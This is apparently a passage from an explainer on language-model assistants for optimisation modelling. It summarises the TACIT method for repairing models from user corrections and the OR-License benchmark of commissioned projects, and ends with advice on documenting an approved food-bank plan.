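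In an example from *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026), a company chooses how many motors to make and how many machines to assemble, and each machine needs a motor. The model omits this requirement, so its best plan is three machines and no motors. The user corrects the plan to two of each. The constraint "no more machines than motors" explains the correction, but so does "at most two machines", or a different profit on each product. Choosing the first explanation requires knowing that motors are used in the machines.

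### Learning rules from many corrections

TACIT repairs a model from a history of corrections, without asking the user anything. Each past case includes the data, the original model's plan, and the plan the user chose instead. A good repair makes the user's plan optimal or nearly optimal, and makes the original plan worse or infeasible. TACIT searches for candidate repairs in two ways and scores each one by the share of past cases in which it fails to do this.

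In the first, a solver searches for a simple inequality that all the users' plans satisfy and that excludes as many of the model's plans as possible. A language model then tidies the result and generalises it. In one staff-scheduling test, the solver found that employees 3 and 5 could not both work on day 7, and the language model correctly inferred the hidden rule that they could not work together on any day.

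In the second, the language model proposes a rule with blanks, and the solver fills in the numbers. For a shipping problem, the language model proposed that goods travelled in batches of a fixed size, and the solver calculated that the size was two. For the food bank, the language model might propose that area B gets at least some share of its need. From one correction, the solver would then calculate a share of 30 per cent, but a fixed minimum of 60 would fit that correction equally well. Corrections from weeks with different levels of need would show which rule was right.

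After either step, the system also recalculates the weights in the objective, because some errors can't be fixed by a rule about the existing choices. Bouscary and colleagues prove this with a small example, which one can picture as a van that may go west, stay put or go east. The true cost includes 1 for driving in either direction, which the model omits. Driving west is worth the cost in some weeks and driving east in others, so no fixed rule can forbid either. When neither direction has any advantage, the model rates driving and staying equally, although the user always prefers to stay, and only adding a cost for driving fixes this.

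The test of TACIT used 38 faulty models covering nine kinds of optimisation problem. Each run used 128 past cases and then had to produce plans for 256 new ones. A repair counted as a recovery only if every new plan was feasible and within 1 per cent of the true optimum. In the comparison method, the language model rewrote the whole optimisation model from the same corrections, with five attempts per run.

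| Language model | Rewriting: average recovery | TACIT: average recovery | TACIT: recovered in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5% | 45.3% | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.0% | 55.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8% | 64.2% | 78.9% |

Bouscary and colleagues summarise the result as 78.9 per cent of the faulty models repaired, but a user who runs the system once should expect the average, 64.2 per cent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recovery was 36 per cent with 32 past cases and hardly improved beyond 64 cases. Recovery fell from 45.3 to 40.5 per cent when the users' plans were up to 5 per cent worse than the best plan.

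The "users" in these tests were hidden optimisation models that applied one consistent rule. A real manager might send more to area B once because a volunteer in A was ill, or might leave a poor plan alone because the van was already waiting. The food bank would also need almost two and a half years to collect 128 weekly plans, while the manager could answer a question about the 60 parcels in a minute. TACIT suits a company better if it corrects dozens of schedules a day and its planners can't easily explain what they do. Since TACIT returns readable rules, the company can ask the planners to check a proposed rule before adopting it.

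### Evidence from paid projects

In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test so far of the whole process, from first question to finished plan. They gave 11 language models the original client materials, with identifying details removed, for 31 tasks from commissioned projects worth $3.68 million in total. The models could write and run code and ask a simulated client up to 200 questions.

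The simulated client works from a list of facts about the business. One language model picks the facts that a question calls for, a conventional program blocks anything the client shouldn't reveal and allows at most three new facts per question, and another language model words the reply. The client gives no advice on modelling. Experts checked 1,020 replies and found 32 faulty. When a language model answered from the full problem text instead, it broke the disclosure rules in 28 per cent of its replies to ordinary questions. Simpler tests that give the simulated user the whole problem may therefore make an interviewer's job too easy.

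A submission counted as feasible only if it passed hidden checks on every test case. The overall score compared the quality of each feasible submission with the human experts' solution that the client had originally accepted, and infeasible submissions scored zero. The experts score 100 by definition, because the test includes only work that clients had accepted. Grok 4.6 did best, with 88.4 per cent of its submissions feasible and an overall score of 86.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.0 and the weakest model, Hy3, scored 43.8. The models' feasible plans were on average 97 to 101 per cent as good as the experts', so most of the gap came from plans that broke a rule. The list of models omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest scores on SWE-Clar.

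Automatic checks weren't always enough. For six bike-sharing tasks, experts had to read the code to see whether it handled risk and uncertainty as the client required, because a feasible plan with a good score could come from the wrong method.

Wang and colleagues sorted the errors into eight categories. The examples here are for the food bank.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Planning collections of donated food instead of deliveries |
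| Data and parameters | Entering 500 people as 500 households |
| Representing decisions | Choosing only a total number of parcels, not one for each area |
| Fixed constraints | Leaving out the promise to area B |
| Changes over time | Not carrying unspent money into next week |
| Uncertainty and available information | Using sign-up figures that arrive after packing |
| Objective and preferences | Counting parcels instead of households |
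| Implementation and delivery | Writing a rule in the model but not in the code |

Implementation errors were the largest category for only two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3. Fixed constraints made up 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's errors, while objectives and uncertainty together made up 69 per cent of Grok 4.6's. This suggests that better coding alone would leave many of the errors in place. Because these are shares of each model's own errors, they don't show that Grok 4.6 gets objectives wrong more often than a weaker model.

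The models also often failed to follow up when something looked wrong, such as an unexpectedly infeasible optimisation model. A full investigation meant proposing an explanation, testing it, interpreting the result and changing something in response. The models completed all four steps in only 24 to 45 per cent of the cases where doing so would have been useful.

Depending on the language model, 86.7 to 98.3 per cent of questions to the client came before the model had written any solver code. Of these early questions, 11 to 37 per cent led to the confirmed solution of a concrete problem. The share was much higher for some later questions, at about 56 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash once it had a first partial plan and 71 per cent for Hy4 preview when it had a complete plan that didn't yet pass its own checks.

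This doesn't prove that asking later makes a question more useful. To count as a success, a question had to address a concrete problem that the model then fixed. "What does a parcel cost in area B?" is essential, but it counts as a failure because nothing has gone wrong yet. Later questions tend to arise because something has gone wrong, so they already have a problem to address. They were also rare, and may have come from a different mix of tasks. A fair test would use the same tasks and have the assistant consult the client again after its first complete plan in a random half of the runs. Until then, it is still sensible for an assistant to ask again when a result looks odd, since asking takes little effort at that point, but the figures are no reason to postpone the early questions.

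### What to hand over

When the manager approves the plan, the assistant should hand over more than the two numbers. Next week somebody else may run the model, and that person won't know that the $10 was a guess or that the 60 came from a promise. The assistant can extend its earlier record of numbers and sources to cover the goal and the rules, and add the events that ought to reopen each entry:

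| Entry | Source | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as many households as possible | The manager | The board or the volunteers dispute this goal |
| $2,000, with nothing carried over | The manager | The amount changes, or unspent money can be kept |
| At least 60 parcels for B, as a fixed number | The manager's promise to volunteers | The promise ends, or fewer than 60 households there need a parcel |
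| $4 a parcel in A | Last month's ledger | The price changes |
| $10 a parcel in B | The assistant's estimate | A bill shows a different price |
| 400 households in need in A | This week's sign-up list | Fewer than 350 sign up |
| 200 households in need in B | City survey last spring | Fewer than 60 need a parcel |
| One parcel per household | Usual practice, confirmed by the manager | The food bank changes its policy |

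The assistant can find the thresholds by solving the model again with different numbers. The plan stays at 350 and 60 whether 350 or 500 households sign up in A, so small changes in the list don't matter. But any increase in the price in B would put the plan over budget. At $12.50 a parcel, the plan would cost $150 more than the food bank has.

The assistant should keep this table with the model and its restatement in plain words. The model should have named rules and its data in a separate file. The assistant should also include the extreme cases and their expected answers, so that anyone who changes a rule can run them again. It should record which readings the manager rejected, who approved the plan, and any objections. Otherwise the next person may reopen a settled question or take a disputed one as settled.

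The record should include any later corrections and the reasons for them. If the manager raises area B's share by hand two weeks in a row, the assistant should ask why before solving the model again.
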